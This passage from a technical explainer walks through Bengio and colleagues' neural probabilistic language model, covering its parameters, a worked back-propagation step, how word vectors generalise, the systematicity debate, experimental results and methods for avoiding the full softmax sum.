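Because e raised to any power is positive, no word gets a probability of zero, and the model needs no smoothing. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A word whose score is one higher than another's is e times as likely, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bengio and colleagues' program therefore subtracts the largest score from every score first, because e^score could otherwise be too large for the computer to represent.

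### What the direct connections do

W contains (n − 1)m weights for each word in the vocabulary and connects x to the scores, bypassing the hidden units. On its own, it could only add up separate contributions from the context words. For example, *hot* would raise the score of *bun* by the same amount in the context *hot weather* as in *hot dog*. The hidden units can respond to combinations of words because the tanh curve makes the effect of one input depend on the others.

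It remained unclear whether the direct connections, W, were worth including. On the Brown corpus, a network without them needed 20 passes through the training text instead of 10, but ended with a slightly lower perplexity. Bengio and colleagues suggest that direct connections make the simpler, additive part of the task quicker to learn. Without them, all information from the context has to pass through the h hidden values, and this bottleneck may make the model generalise better.

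The model represents each word as context by its vector in C, and as a candidate for the next word by its row of U (and its row of W, if there is one). This serves the same purpose as Goodman's two classes per word, since *a* and *an* can have similar rows of U but different vectors in C. However, the output side does not share what the model learns about similar words. In the toy model, *cat* and *dog* happen to have the same row of U, but training has to learn each row separately.

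### Counting the parameters

The model's *parameters*, its adjustable numbers, are the entries of C, H, d, U, W and b. One network for the Brown corpus had a vocabulary of 16,383 words, four words of context (n = 5), 60 numbers per word vector and 50 hidden units, which gives the following sizes.

| Part | Size | Parameters in the Brown network |
|---|---|---|
| C, word vectors | \|V\| × m | 982,980 |
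| W, direct connections | \|V\| × (n − 1)m | 3,931,920 |
| U, hidden units to scores | \|V\| × h | 819,150 |
| b, constants for the scores | \|V\| | 16,383 |
| H, context to hidden units | h × (n − 1)m | 12,000 |
| d, constants for the hidden units | h | 50 |
| Total | | 5,762,483 |

The first four parts have |V| rows each. One word's rows together contain m + (n − 1)m + h + 1 numbers, which simplifies to 1 + nm + h. The last two parts have h rows, with (n − 1)m + 1 numbers in each. The total is therefore

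|V|(1 + nm + h) + h(1 + (n − 1)m)

The number of parameters grows in proportion to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the context. In the Brown network, each new vocabulary word adds 351 parameters. A fifth word of context would add m(|V| + h) = 985,980, most of them in the direct-connection matrix W. Without direct connections, it would add only 3,000. A full table of five-word sequences over the same vocabulary would have 16,383⁵ (about 1.2 × 10²¹) cells, and each extra word of context would multiply that by 16,383.

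N-gram programs, however, store only the sequences that occur, not the full table, and the 800,000 training words of the Brown corpus contain fewer than 800,000 different five-word sequences. By that measure the neural network is the larger model, with about seven parameters for every word of training text. An n-gram count applies to only one sequence, whereas the network uses the same vectors and weights to compute the probability of the last word in any of the 1.2 × 10²¹ possible five-word sequences from all four words before it.

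With so many parameters, the network can also fit chance patterns in the training text. On the Brown corpus, Bengio and colleagues stopped training when perplexity on the validation text no longer improved. They also used *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing it. They applied it to the word vectors as well as to the weights. Doubling every number in C while halving H and W leaves all predictions unchanged, so if the decay affected only H and W, these could in theory shrink towards zero while the word vectors grew without limit. Bengio and colleagues did not observe this in practice.

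### One training step

Each training step uses the gradient of the log-probability of the word that came next. The program computes this gradient first with respect to the scores, then works backwards through the network to the weights and word vectors. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described this procedure, called *back-propagation*, which Hinton also used for the family trees.

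The calculation at the output is short. If word w occurred, the logarithm of its probability is

log P(w | context) = y_w − log Σⱼ e^(yⱼ)

Raising y_w slightly raises the first term by the same amount. Raising any score yⱼ, including y_w itself, raises the second term by P(j | context) times as much. The *error* on each score, meaning the rate at which the log-probability rises with that score, is therefore

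errorⱼ = (1 if word j occurred, otherwise 0) − P(j | context)

Suppose the next word after *the cat* in the training text is *slept*. The error on *slept* is 1 − 0.259 = 0.741. The errors on the other words are the negatives of their probabilities: −0.089 for *the*, −0.121 each for *cat* and *dog*, and −0.410 for *barked*. The errors always sum to zero, and the wrong word with the highest probability gets the strongest downward correction.

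Each constant in b changes by the learning rate times the word's error, and each row of U changes by the learning rate times the error times the hidden values, a. With a learning rate of 0.1 (a hundred times the rate at which Bengio and colleagues started, so that the changes are visible), the row for *slept* becomes

(1, 1) + 0.1 × 0.741 × (0.762, −0.462) = (1.056, 0.966)

A hidden unit affects all the scores, so its own rate combines all the errors. The program multiplies each word's error by the weight that connects the unit to that word, and adds up the products. For the first hidden unit this gives

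(−0.089) × (−1) + 0.741 × 1 + (−0.410) × 1 = 0.420

For the second unit, the sum is 0.500. The program then multiplies each sum by the slope of the tanh curve, 1 − a², where a is the unit's value. The slopes are 0.420 and 0.786, so the rates before the tanh are 0.177 and 0.393. (When a unit's value is close to 1 or −1, the curve is nearly flat, so the correction is small.) The constants in d change by 0.1 times these rates, to 0.018 and −0.061. Each row of H changes by 0.1 times its unit's rate times x.

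The same step, taken once more, reaches the word vectors. The first number in x belongs to *cat* and feeds the two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, so its rate is 0.177 − 0.393 = −0.216. The second feeds only the second unit, with weight 1, and has a rate of 0.393. The new vector for *cat* is

C(cat) = (0.6, 0.2) + 0.1 × (−0.216, 0.393) = (0.578, 0.239)

The vector for *the* changes from (0.2, −0.4) to (0.2, −0.418). Its first number does not change because both weights on it are zero. If the network has direct connections, the errors also reach x through W, and the program adds the two contributions. It computes all the rates from the old weights, even though it changes the weights in the same step.

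With all the new numbers in place, the probabilities after *the cat* are as follows.

| Word | Before | Error | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.089 | −0.089 | 0.082 |
| cat | 0.121 | −0.121 | 0.123 |
| dog | 0.121 | −0.121 | 0.123 |
| slept | 0.259 | 0.741 | 0.310 |
| barked | 0.410 | −0.410 | 0.362 |

The loss on this example falls from 1.95 bits to 1.69. *Cat* and *dog* become slightly more likely, although their errors were negative, because both have positive weights on the second hidden unit. The step raised that unit's value from −0.46 to −0.36, mainly because of the error on *slept*. Such side effects are unavoidable when words share hidden units, and training on later examples has to correct the harmful ones.

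Only the vectors of the context words changed, so the rows of C for *dog*, *slept* and *barked* are the same as before. In the Brown network, each step changes at most four of the 16,383 word vectors, but it changes every row of U, W and b because every word in the vocabulary has an error, which makes training slow. Each occurrence of a word is in the context for the next four predictions, so a word that occurs four times in the training text gets only 16 corrections to its vector per pass, while *the* gets many thousands.

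The word vectors start as small random numbers, between −0.01 and 0.01 in the 2000 experiments. The hidden units also need different starting weights because, as Hinton points out, two units with the same connections and the same weights would always receive the same corrections and so stay identical. Bengio and colleagues also tried starting from word vectors computed from counts, which saved about two passes through the text and improved perplexity by less than 0.3%. In the 2003 experiments, the learning rate fell gradually, by about 40% over training on Associated Press news.

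### Scoring the next word by its own vector

The 2000 version compares two network architectures. The *direct* architecture, described above, takes the context once and computes scores for all words together. The *cycling* architecture takes the vectors of the context words and of one candidate for the next word, and computes a single score for that candidate. To predict the word after *the cat*, the toy model would run five times, once for each of the candidates *the*, *cat*, *dog*, *slept* and *barked*. A softmax over the five scores would then give the probabilities.

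The cycling architecture uses the same vector in C for a word whether the word is part of the context or a candidate for the next word, so it needs no separate row of output weights for each word. What the model learns about *dog* from the words that follow it can also help to predict *dog*.

It can even give a probability to a word outside the vocabulary. Suppose the next word after *the cat* is *purred*, which the toy model lacks. Bengio and colleagues construct a first vector for such a word by averaging the vectors of the words that the model expected in its place, weighted by their probabilities. With the probabilities from before the training step, that is

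0.089 × C(the) + 0.121 × C(cat) + 0.121 × C(dog) + 0.259 × C(slept) + 0.410 × C(barked) = (−0.20, 0.32)

This point is closer to *slept* and *barked* than to the other three words, which makes sense for a verb. The direct architecture can use the new vector when *purred* is in the context, but it cannot predict *purred*, because the word has no row in U.

Despite these advantages, the direct architecture performed about 2% better, possibly because it has separate weights for every candidate word and can fit each one more closely. The main 2003 experiments also use it.

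The 2003 paper also describes a variant in which the network computes an *energy*, E, for the whole sequence of n words. The term comes from physics, where a system is more likely to be in a state of low energy than in one of high energy. Here a low E means a likely sequence:

E(context, w) = v · tanh(d + Hx) + the sum of the constants b for all n words

P(w | context) = e^(−E(context, w)) / Σᵢ e^(−E(context, i))

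As in the cycling architecture, x includes the vector of the candidate w, so H now has nm columns. The list v holds one weight per hidden unit, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The constants for the context words are the same for every candidate, so they cancel in the division and only the candidate's constant affects the result. This variant has |V|(1 + m) + h(2 + nm) parameters. With the sizes of the Brown network, that is about a million, compared with 5.76 million for the direct architecture with W and 1.83 million without it.

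The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each hidden unit multiplies the candidate's probability, before the division, by its own factor. Bengio and colleagues relate this to Hinton's *products of experts*, models that multiply the outputs of many simple components, so that a candidate needs a reasonable score from all of them. Such models are often hard to train when they score whole sentences, because turning their scores into probabilities requires summing over every possible sentence. The energy variant predicts one word at a time, so it only has to sum over the vocabulary.

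## How word vectors give probability to unseen sentences

Bengio and colleagues use two sentences to explain why their network should do better than an n-gram model. In their example, the training text contains *The cat is walking in the bedroom*, and the test text contains *A dog was running in a room*. The sentences share only the word *in* and no pair of neighbouring words, so an n-gram model learns almost nothing about one from the other.

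Training should give similar vectors to words that play similar roles in sentences, such as *cat* and *dog*, *the* and *a*, *is* and *was*, *walking* and *running*, or *bedroom* and *room*. The network is a smooth function of these vectors, so a small change in its input makes only a small change in its output. Replacing *cat* with *dog* in the context should therefore barely change the probabilities of the next word. So when training raises the probability of one sentence, it also raises the probability of sentences made of similar words.

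*The cat is walking in the bedroom* and *A dog was running in a room* differ in six places. Choosing either word at each place gives 2⁶ = 64 sentences, such as *The dog was walking in a bedroom*, and one training sentence carries information about all of them. With ten similar words to choose from at each place, there would be a million. Bengio and colleagues call this fighting the curse of dimensionality "with its own weapons", because each word added to a sentence multiplies both the number of possible sentences and the number that resemble a given training sentence.

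### A small example

Suppose a training text consists of ten copies of *the cat slept* and ten of *the dog barked*, all as separate sentences. A back-off n-gram model that subtracts 1/2 from each count gives *barked* a probability of 9.5/10 = 0.95 after *the dog*, which leaves 0.05 for the other four words. None of them follows *dog* in the training text, so the model splits the 0.05 among them in proportion to their overall frequency. *The* occurs 20 times and *cat*, *dog* and *slept* ten times each, so *the* gets 0.02 and the others get 0.01 each. The model therefore gives *the dog the* twice the probability of *the dog slept*.

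Adding one more copy of *the cat slept* to the training text raises the probability of *slept* after *the dog* from 0.0100 to 0.0104, only because *slept* has become a more common word. The probability of *cat* after *the dog* rises by the same amount for the same reason, although *the dog cat* is not English. Kneser-Ney smoothing would leave both estimates unchanged, because *slept* and *cat* still follow only one distinct word each.

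The toy network described earlier took one training step on the same sentence. Its vectors for *cat* and *dog* were (0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.3), and the step did not change the vector for *dog*. The table shows the probability of *slept* in three contexts before and after the step.

| Context | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | 0.259 | 0.310 | +0.051 |
| the dog | 0.275 | 0.320 | +0.045 |
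| the barked | 0.215 | 0.230 | +0.015 |

The probability of *slept* rises almost as much after *the dog* as after *the cat*, because *dog* and *cat* feed nearly the same numbers into the same weights. It rises a third as much after *the barked*, whose last word has a very different vector. The probability of *cat* after *the dog* falls slightly, from 0.134 to 0.133. The toy network and the back-off model can be compared on which probabilities a new example changes, but not on the probabilities themselves, because the toy network's numbers do not come from the 20 sentences.

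The function's smoothness depends on the size of the weights. Swapping *cat* for *dog* changes the totals entering the two hidden units from 1.0 and −0.5 to 0.9 and −0.3. The slope of the tanh curve is at most 1, so the hidden values change by at most 0.1 and 0.2. The score of *slept* has a weight of 1 on each unit, so it can change by at most 0.3, and it actually rises by 0.13. With weights ten times as large, the same small difference between *cat* and *dog* could reverse the prediction. Weight decay, which Bengio and colleagues used to limit overfitting, also keeps the predictions for similar words close together.

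The claim about 64 sentences needs a qualification, because similar vectors help only when a word is context for later words. They don't help when the word is being predicted, because each word has its own row of output weights. In a model with four words of context, swapping *cat* for *dog* changes five factors in the probability of the sentence. Training on the cat sentence helps with four of them, the probabilities of *is*, *walking*, *in* and *the*. It tends to lower the fifth, P(dog | the), because softmax probabilities sum to one and a higher probability for *cat* leaves less for other words. In the toy network, the training step on *the cat slept* lowered the probability of *barked* after *the dog* from 0.368 to 0.334, although *slept* and *barked* have similar vectors.

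### Why words used alike get similar vectors

The toy network's vectors for *cat* and *dog* are similar by design, but a real network has to learn this similarity through training. The random starting values are tiny, so every word is close to every other at first, and much of training consists of moving words apart.

The direction in which a context word's vector moves depends on the next word. The example *the cat slept* moved the vector of *cat* by (−0.022, 0.039). From the same starting weights, *the dog slept* would move the vector of *dog* by almost the same amount, (−0.020, 0.042), while *the dog barked* would move it in roughly the opposite direction, by (0.071, −0.050). Over many examples, the vectors of words that precede the same words move closer together, and those of words that precede different words move apart.

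Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out where this process ends by letting each context's vector take any value and following training until the loss could fall no further. The vectors of contexts with the same set of possible next words end up pointing in the same direction, even if those words follow them with different frequencies. A separate component of the vectors encodes the frequencies, and it stays limited in size while the component along the shared direction grows. A small transformer trained on simplified short stories with 104 different words came close to the predicted arrangement. However, the analysis assumes that each vector has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, while Bengio and colleagues used at most 100 numbers per vector for about 17,000 words.

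With so few numbers, a vector cannot record every difference between words. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, found that in sentences of the form *The organism that grows roots is the tulip*, the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Their theory implies that a network learns the stronger patterns sooner. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) similarly concludes that in simpler models that learn only word vectors, each added dimension lets the vectors keep a finer distinction. This fits a result on the Brown corpus, where doubling one network's vectors from 30 numbers to 60 lowered its perplexity from 279 to 268.

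### Rare words and misleading neighbours

Training rarely updates a rare word's vector, so the vector stays near its starting point, close to zero and to the vectors of other rare words, whatever they mean. This does limited harm when the rare word appears in the context, because a vector near zero adds almost nothing to the hidden units and the network in effect predicts from the remaining words. But the network has also had too few examples to place the rare word near similar common words, so it can apply little of what it has learned about them to the rare word.

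Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, measured how much evidence such a placement takes. They trained transformers on an artificial task with three input tokens. One random table mapped the first two tokens to a hidden value, and another mapped that value and the third token to the answer. Two pairs with the same hidden value are therefore interchangeable, as *cat* and *dog* nearly are. A model can discover this if it sees both pairs give the same answers with some of the same third tokens. It can then fill in the answers it has not seen.

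Accuracy rose with the number of shared third tokens, although one would be enough in principle. Cases with only a few shared tokens improved slowly, even over 50,000 passes through the data. For inputs that no chain of such substitutions could reach, accuracy stayed at the chance level of about one in 50. Inside the transformer, the vectors for interchangeable pairs formed tight clusters, which were tighter where the evidence was stronger. Chang and colleagues suggest that these results help explain why language models do badly on rare combinations in ordinary text.

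Common words can have misleading neighbours too, because their vectors are trained only to help predict the next word. In business news, the opposites *rose* and *fell* both come before *sharply*, *slightly* and *by*, so their vectors should end up close, which helps the network predict those words. But *rose to a record* is usually followed by *high*, and *fell to a record* by *low*. The network can learn this difference if the two vectors differ in some number that the weights can amplify. Until it has seen enough examples of both phrases, it will give *high* too much probability after *fell to a record*.

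Numbers raise the same problem. *Eleven* and *twelve* fit into nearly all the same sentences, yet *twelve months in a* usually continues with *year* and *eleven months in a* with *row*. Similar names can also lead to factual errors. A model trained on *Mozart was born in Salzburg* may incorrectly give a higher probability to *Haydn was born in Salzburg* because the names are similar. Modern models appear to have a related weakness. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that language models tend to learn which names occur together instead of the fact that connects them.

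The Associated Press experiment could not reveal errors of this kind because Bengio and colleagues replaced all proper nouns in that corpus with one symbol, so Mozart and Haydn became identical, and all numbers with a few others. They do point out a weakness with words that have several meanings. *Bank*, for example, has a single vector for sentences about both rivers and money. The hidden units can partly compensate by combining *bank* with the other words in the context. Bengio and colleagues were also looking into giving such words several vectors, one for each sense.

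### Similarity and rules

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, had raised a more general objection. They were writing about the human mind, but their argument applies to anything that generalises by similarity. Any English speaker who understands *John loves the girl* also understands *the girl loves John*, a connection between abilities that Fodor and Pylyshyn call *systematicity*. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by the structure of sentences. Both sentences consist of the same parts, and the rule that combines them applies to any part of the right type. A neural network might learn to handle both sentences, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will.

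They also responded to the appeal to nearby vectors. They wrote that practically any theory of the mind implies some measure of distance between representations, so the interesting question is whether a theory supplies "the right distance measure".

This objection applies to the network of Bengio and colleagues. Its vectors relate similar words, such as *girl* and *boy*, but not a sentence and its reversal. Each position has its own weights, so what the network learns about *John* in one position carries over to another only through the shared vector. If the training text contains *the boy loves Bill*, the network can give probability to *the girl loves John* by substituting similar words. If the training text contains no sentence with that structure, the network has no rule for building one. But a language model can achieve low perplexity without being systematic, because the score depends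 mostly on common patterns.

Some replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed networks with more structure. Paul Smolensky multiplied the vector of each word by a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and added up the results. *John loves the girl* and *the girl loves John* then use the same word and role vectors, but pair them differently. Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that researchers had already built many networks with structured representations, so structure could not be the real point of disagreement. *Systematicity* describes simulations in which ordinary feedforward networks, the type that Bengio and colleagues later used, generalised less well than human subjects. Networks built on products like Smolensky's overcame this limitation.

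Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard transformer but changed its training. They invented small languages in which some words stand for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples from one such language and then interpreted ten new instructions, and 80.7% of their answers were correct. A transformer trained on many such languages reached 82.4% and made some of the same types of mistake. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

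Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the most systematic of Lake and Baroni's networks on 100 other instructions, using every assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51 of them, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. It could learn an operation that repeats a circle between two and eight times, the range in its training, but not one that repeats it nine times or just once. This makes it unlikely that the network learned a general rule for repeating, since such a rule would also work for more than eight repetitions. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of systematicity, which good performance alone does not provide.

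Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found one reason why experiments in this area disagree. They trained small transformers to apply chains of simple operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels, and tested them on new chains of the same operations. Many chains are equivalent. For example, sorting and then keeping the vowels gives the same string as doing these in the reverse order. Transformers trained only on final answers did well when the test chains had equivalents in the training data, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when none of the test chains did.

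These transformers could substitute one item for another that behaves similarly, which is how word vectors generalise, but they could not combine familiar operations into a new function. They were small networks given a narrow task and no way to write down intermediate steps, so their failure does not show that the largest current models have the same limit.

### Learning grammar from related sentences

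Results on ordinary text are more favourable to generalisation by similarity. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed every phrase like *a beautiful five days* from the training text, and transformers still generalised to the construction. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes similar tests on a wide range of constructions and concludes that memorising the training text cannot explain the models' success.

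Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the sentences that make this possible. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they estimated how much every training sentence contributed to a model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. They set aside the sentences that contain the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

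The influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than the random ones did, but they fully or partly met the structural conditions that define a phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the random sentences' rate. Similar grammar seems to have mattered more than shared words. However, the measure of shared words counts only exact matches, so it would miss the similarity between *dog* in one sentence and *cat* in the test sentence.

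Language models do not always learn how to use a new word from the sentences that contain it. Oba and colleagues (2024), whose work Sindlinger and colleagues also summarise, inserted invented words into the training text. A model learned which pronoun goes with a word after seeing it in sentences like *X loves herself*, but not after seeing it only in sentences like *X helping the child loves herself*.

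### Results on the Brown corpus

Bengio and colleagues measured the network's perplexity on whole test texts and never tested unseen sentences separately. Most of their evidence comes from the Brown corpus of 1.18 million words. The table gives the main test results from 2003. "Mixed" means they averaged the network's probabilities equally with those of an interpolated trigram model.

| Model | Words of context | Alone | Mixed |
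|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 100 hidden units, 30 numbers per word, no direct connections | 4 | 276 | 252 |
| Network, 50 hidden units, 60 numbers per word | 4 | 268 | 257 |
| Network, 50 hidden units, 30 numbers per word | 4 | 279 | 259 |
| Network, 50 hidden units, 30 numbers per word | 2 | 293 | 270 |
| Network, no hidden units, 60 numbers per word | 4 | 310 | 272 |
| Class-based n-gram, 500 classes | 2 | 312 | |
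| Modified Kneser-Ney | 3 | 321 | |
| Interpolated trigram | 2 | 336 | |

The headline comparison is between a mixture that includes the neural network, with a perplexity of 252, and a single class-based model, with a perplexity of 312. The difference is 0.31 bits per word. On its own, the network had a perplexity of 276, which is still clearly better than the class-based model, by 0.18 bits per word. That gap is larger than the one between the class-based model and Kneser-Ney.

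Averaging two models' probabilities helps when the models give low probability to different words. Suppose the network gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 to two words that occur, and the trigram model gives them 0.001 and 0.1. Each model alone has a perplexity of 100. Their average gives both words 0.0505, for a perplexity of about 20. Averaging with the trigram model lowered every network's perplexity on the Brown corpus, so the two models must often have failed on different words, probably because counts are more exact for frequent phrases, while vectors do better in contexts that the training text lacks.

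N-gram models also improve when mixed with one another, as Goodman's combined model had shown, but the n-gram models in the table were not mixed this way. A fully fair test would have compared the best mixture that includes the network with the best mixture that does not.

### Context, hidden units and frozen vectors

More context helped the neural networks but barely helped the n-gram models. Going from two words of context to four lowered one network's perplexity from 293 to 279, while Kneser-Ney's fell from 323 with two words to 321 with three and then stayed there. In the 2000 experiments, Bengio and colleagues tested the cycling architecture with up to eight words of context. Its perplexity was 302 with one word, 291 with three, 281 with five and 279 with eight. Even with one word, it beat the smoothed trigram model, which used two words and had a perplexity of 348.

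The small gain beyond five words may reflect the size of the corpus. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive how much context a given amount of training text allows a model to use. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β), where β is a constant that can be measured for each corpus. A sample of P tokens measures such links with a random error of about P^(−1/2). A link is useful only while it is stronger than the error, that is, up to a distance of about

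n* = P^(1/(2β))

If β were 1, doubling the usable context would take four times as much text. Transformers trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles closely matched the theory's predictions. Cagnetta and colleagues do not expect the theory to hold for n-gram models or shallow networks, which they think still suffer from the curse of dimensionality as the context grows. The network of Bengio and colleagues has one hidden layer, so by this account its vectors reduce the curse without removing it.

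The experiments gave conflicting results on how much the hidden units matter. In 2000, a network with direct connections had a perplexity of 275 with no hidden units, 267 with 10 and 265 with 40 or 80. Nearly all of its advantage over the trigram model therefore came from adding up separate contributions from the word vectors. In 2003, the network without hidden units had a perplexity of 310, about the same as the class-based model, and adding 50 hidden units lowered it to 268. The 2000 and 2003 networks differed in vector size, context length and training, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

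The earlier test with frozen vectors is the most direct evidence on the argument about similar words. Bengio and colleagues made these vectors by counting how often each word occurs in about 9,000 frequent contexts and compressing the counts to 30 numbers per word. Words used in similar ways therefore had similar vectors from the start, but the network scored 345.8, barely better than the trigram model's 348 and much worse than the 265 it reached with joint training.

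Similar words therefore needed vectors that were similar in the ways that matter for predicting the next word, not just any similar vectors. This recalls Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark about the right measure of distance. The test covered only one way of computing vectors from counts, and other fixed vectors might have done better.

### Larger corpora

The 2000 experiments also included the French version of the Hansard corpus, the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, with 32 million training words. The best mixture of a network and a trigram model had a perplexity of 44.8, compared with 54.1 for the trigram model alone. One network scored 46.7 by itself and 45.1 in a mixture.

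The smoothed trigram was the only n-gram model in the 2000 comparison, and it was a weak one. On the Associated Press corpus in 2003, a model of the same type had a perplexity of 132, while Kneser-Ney with four words of context had 117. If Kneser-Ney had improved on the trigram by the same proportion on Hansard, its perplexity would have been about 48. The unmixed network's perplexity would still have been lower, but by about 3% instead of 14%.

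The Associated Press experiment did use the stronger baseline, Kneser-Ney. With 14 million words of training text, the network mixed with a trigram model had a perplexity of 109, against 117 for Kneser-Ney. That is a difference of 0.10 bits per word, a third of the difference on the Brown corpus. Bengio and colleagues don't report a perplexity for the network alone. On the Brown corpus, mixing lowered the perplexity of networks with hidden units by 4 to 9%. If it had the same effect here, the network alone would have had a perplexity between about 114 and 120, so it may not have beaten Kneser-Ney.

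The smaller gap has two plausible explanations. Counts become more reliable with more text, which leaves less for similar words to contribute. The network was also probably too small and had too little training. It had only 60 hidden units, and it showed no sign of overfitting after five passes through the text. Further training might well have improved it, but those five passes had already taken three weeks on 40 processors. When researchers rebuilt the model on a larger scale in 2021, it did much better than its reputation suggested.

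## The cost of scoring every word in the vocabulary

Nearly all the computation in those three weeks went into the network's last layer. The softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary, so a program that needs only the probability of *slept* still has to score every other word. An n-gram model avoids this sum because smoothing makes its probabilities add up to one in advance, and the program only looks up a few stored numbers.

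The Associated Press network had 17,964 words in its vocabulary, five words of context (n = 6), 100 numbers per word vector, 60 hidden units and direct connections. Bengio and colleagues estimate the work for one prediction by counting weights:

| Step | Formula | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all words | \|V\|(1 + (n − 1)m + h) | 10,077,804 |
| Hidden units | h(1 + (n − 1)m) | 30,060 |
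| Word vectors of the context | (n − 1)m | 500 |

Computing the scores accounts for 99.7% of the total computation. Removing the direct connections would cut the total by a factor of nine, but the scores would still account for 97% of what remained.

Bengio and colleagues responded by dividing the vocabulary among processors. They had first tried giving each processor different training examples, on a machine where all processors share one memory. That worked well once they let the processors update the parameters without waiting for each other, even though some updates were occasionally overwritten, but such machines were expensive. On a cheaper cluster of separate computers, the same approach would have required repeatedly sending almost 100 megabytes of parameters over the network.

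Each processor kept the output weights for its own block of the vocabulary, about 450 words with 40 processors. For every training example, all processors computed the same hidden values. Each then scored the words in its block and summed e^score over them. The processors exchanged these partial sums, one number each, and added them to get the denominator of the softmax. In the backward pass, each processor computed its block's contribution to the gradient for the hidden units and word vectors, and the processors summed these contributions too. Communication took a fifteenth of the time. But the method divided the work among processors without reducing the total, and later researchers looked for ways to compute fewer scores.

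### Short lists

A few words make up most of any text, so a network that predicts only the common words can still handle most predictions. Schwenk and Gauvain (2005), in *Training Neural Network Language Models On Very Large Corpora*, did this in a speech recogniser for French broadcast news. Its vocabulary had 65,301 words. The network scored the 8,192 most frequent ones, the *short list*, and a Kneser-Ney model predicted the others:

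P(w | context) = P_network(w | context) × S(context) if w is on the short list

P(w | context) = P_n-gram(w | context) if it is not

S(context) is the total probability that the n-gram model gives to the words on the short list. Suppose it is 0.9, and the network gives one of these words a probability of 0.2. That word's final probability is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The unlisted words keep their n-gram probabilities, which total 0.1, so all the probabilities still add up to one.

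With 500 hidden units and three words of context, the short list reduces the work per prediction from about 33 million operations to 4 million. It covered about 85% of the probabilities the recogniser needed. Rare words get their probabilities from counts alone, although counts are least reliable for them. They can still appear in the context, where the network uses their vectors as usual.

### Estimating the gradient from a sample

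Training can also get by without the full sum. In terms of the scores, the gradient for one training example is

gradient of log P(w | context) = gradient of y_w − Σⱼ P(j | context) × gradient of yⱼ

The sum on the right is a weighted average over the vocabulary, and a random sample of words can estimate an average. Drawing words with the network's own probabilities would require all the scores, which defeats the purpose. Senécal and Bengio (2003), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling to Accelerate Training of a Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, drew them from a cheap n-gram model, Q, and corrected for the difference by giving each drawn word x the weight

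v(x) = e^(y_x) / Q(x)

The weights, divided by their total, replace the probabilities in the sum. This is *importance sampling*.

In the toy model, e^score after *the cat* was 2.142 for *barked* and 0.630 for *cat*. Suppose Q gives every word a probability of 0.2 and the program draws these two. Dividing each value by 0.2 gives weights of 10.7 and 3.15, and dividing those by their sum gives estimated probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. The ratio between them is right, but both probabilities are too large because the other three words are missing. This error shrinks as the sample grows. If Q had instead given *barked* a probability of 0.001, its weight would be 2,142, or 99.9% of the total, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on that word.

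Senécal and Bengio monitored this danger with the *effective sample size*, (Σv)² / Σv², which is 1.5 for the first pair of weights and 1.0 for the second. The program kept drawing words until the effective sample size reached 50, and computed the full sum if that took too many draws. When Q was the frequency of each word, training on the Brown corpus ran 19 times faster, but the number of draws needed rose steeply as the network learned and its probabilities moved away from Q. They adjusted Q during training by shifting its probabilities for the drawn words towards the network's.

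With this change, the network reached in 26 hours the test perplexity that exact training had reached in 113 days, a 100-fold speed-up. The comparison somewhat favors sampling because the network used the cycling architecture, so exact training had to compute the hidden layer separately for each of 14,847 words. Sampling also does not speed up a trained model, which still needs the full sum to compute a probability.

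### A tree of yes-or-no decisions

Morin and Bengio (2005), in *Hierarchical Probabilistic Neural Network Language Model*, changed the model so that it never needs to sum over the whole vocabulary. They placed the words at the leaves of a binary tree. Starting at the root, the model gives a probability to going left or right at each branching point on the path to a word. The word's probability is the product of the probabilities along that path.

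In the toy vocabulary, the first decision might separate the verbs from the other words, and the next might separate *slept* from *barked*. If the model gives the verbs 0.7 and then gives *slept* 0.4, the probability of *slept* is 0.28 and that of *barked* is 0.42. The other three words share the remaining 0.3. The probabilities of the two options at each branching point add up to one, so the probabilities of all the words do too.

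In a balanced binary tree for the 17,964 words of the Associated Press vocabulary, 14,804 words need 14 decisions and the other 3,160 need 15, because 14 binary decisions can distinguish only 2¹⁴ = 16,384 words. A training step computes and corrects the decisions at no more than 15 branching points, whereas the softmax needs 17,964 scores.

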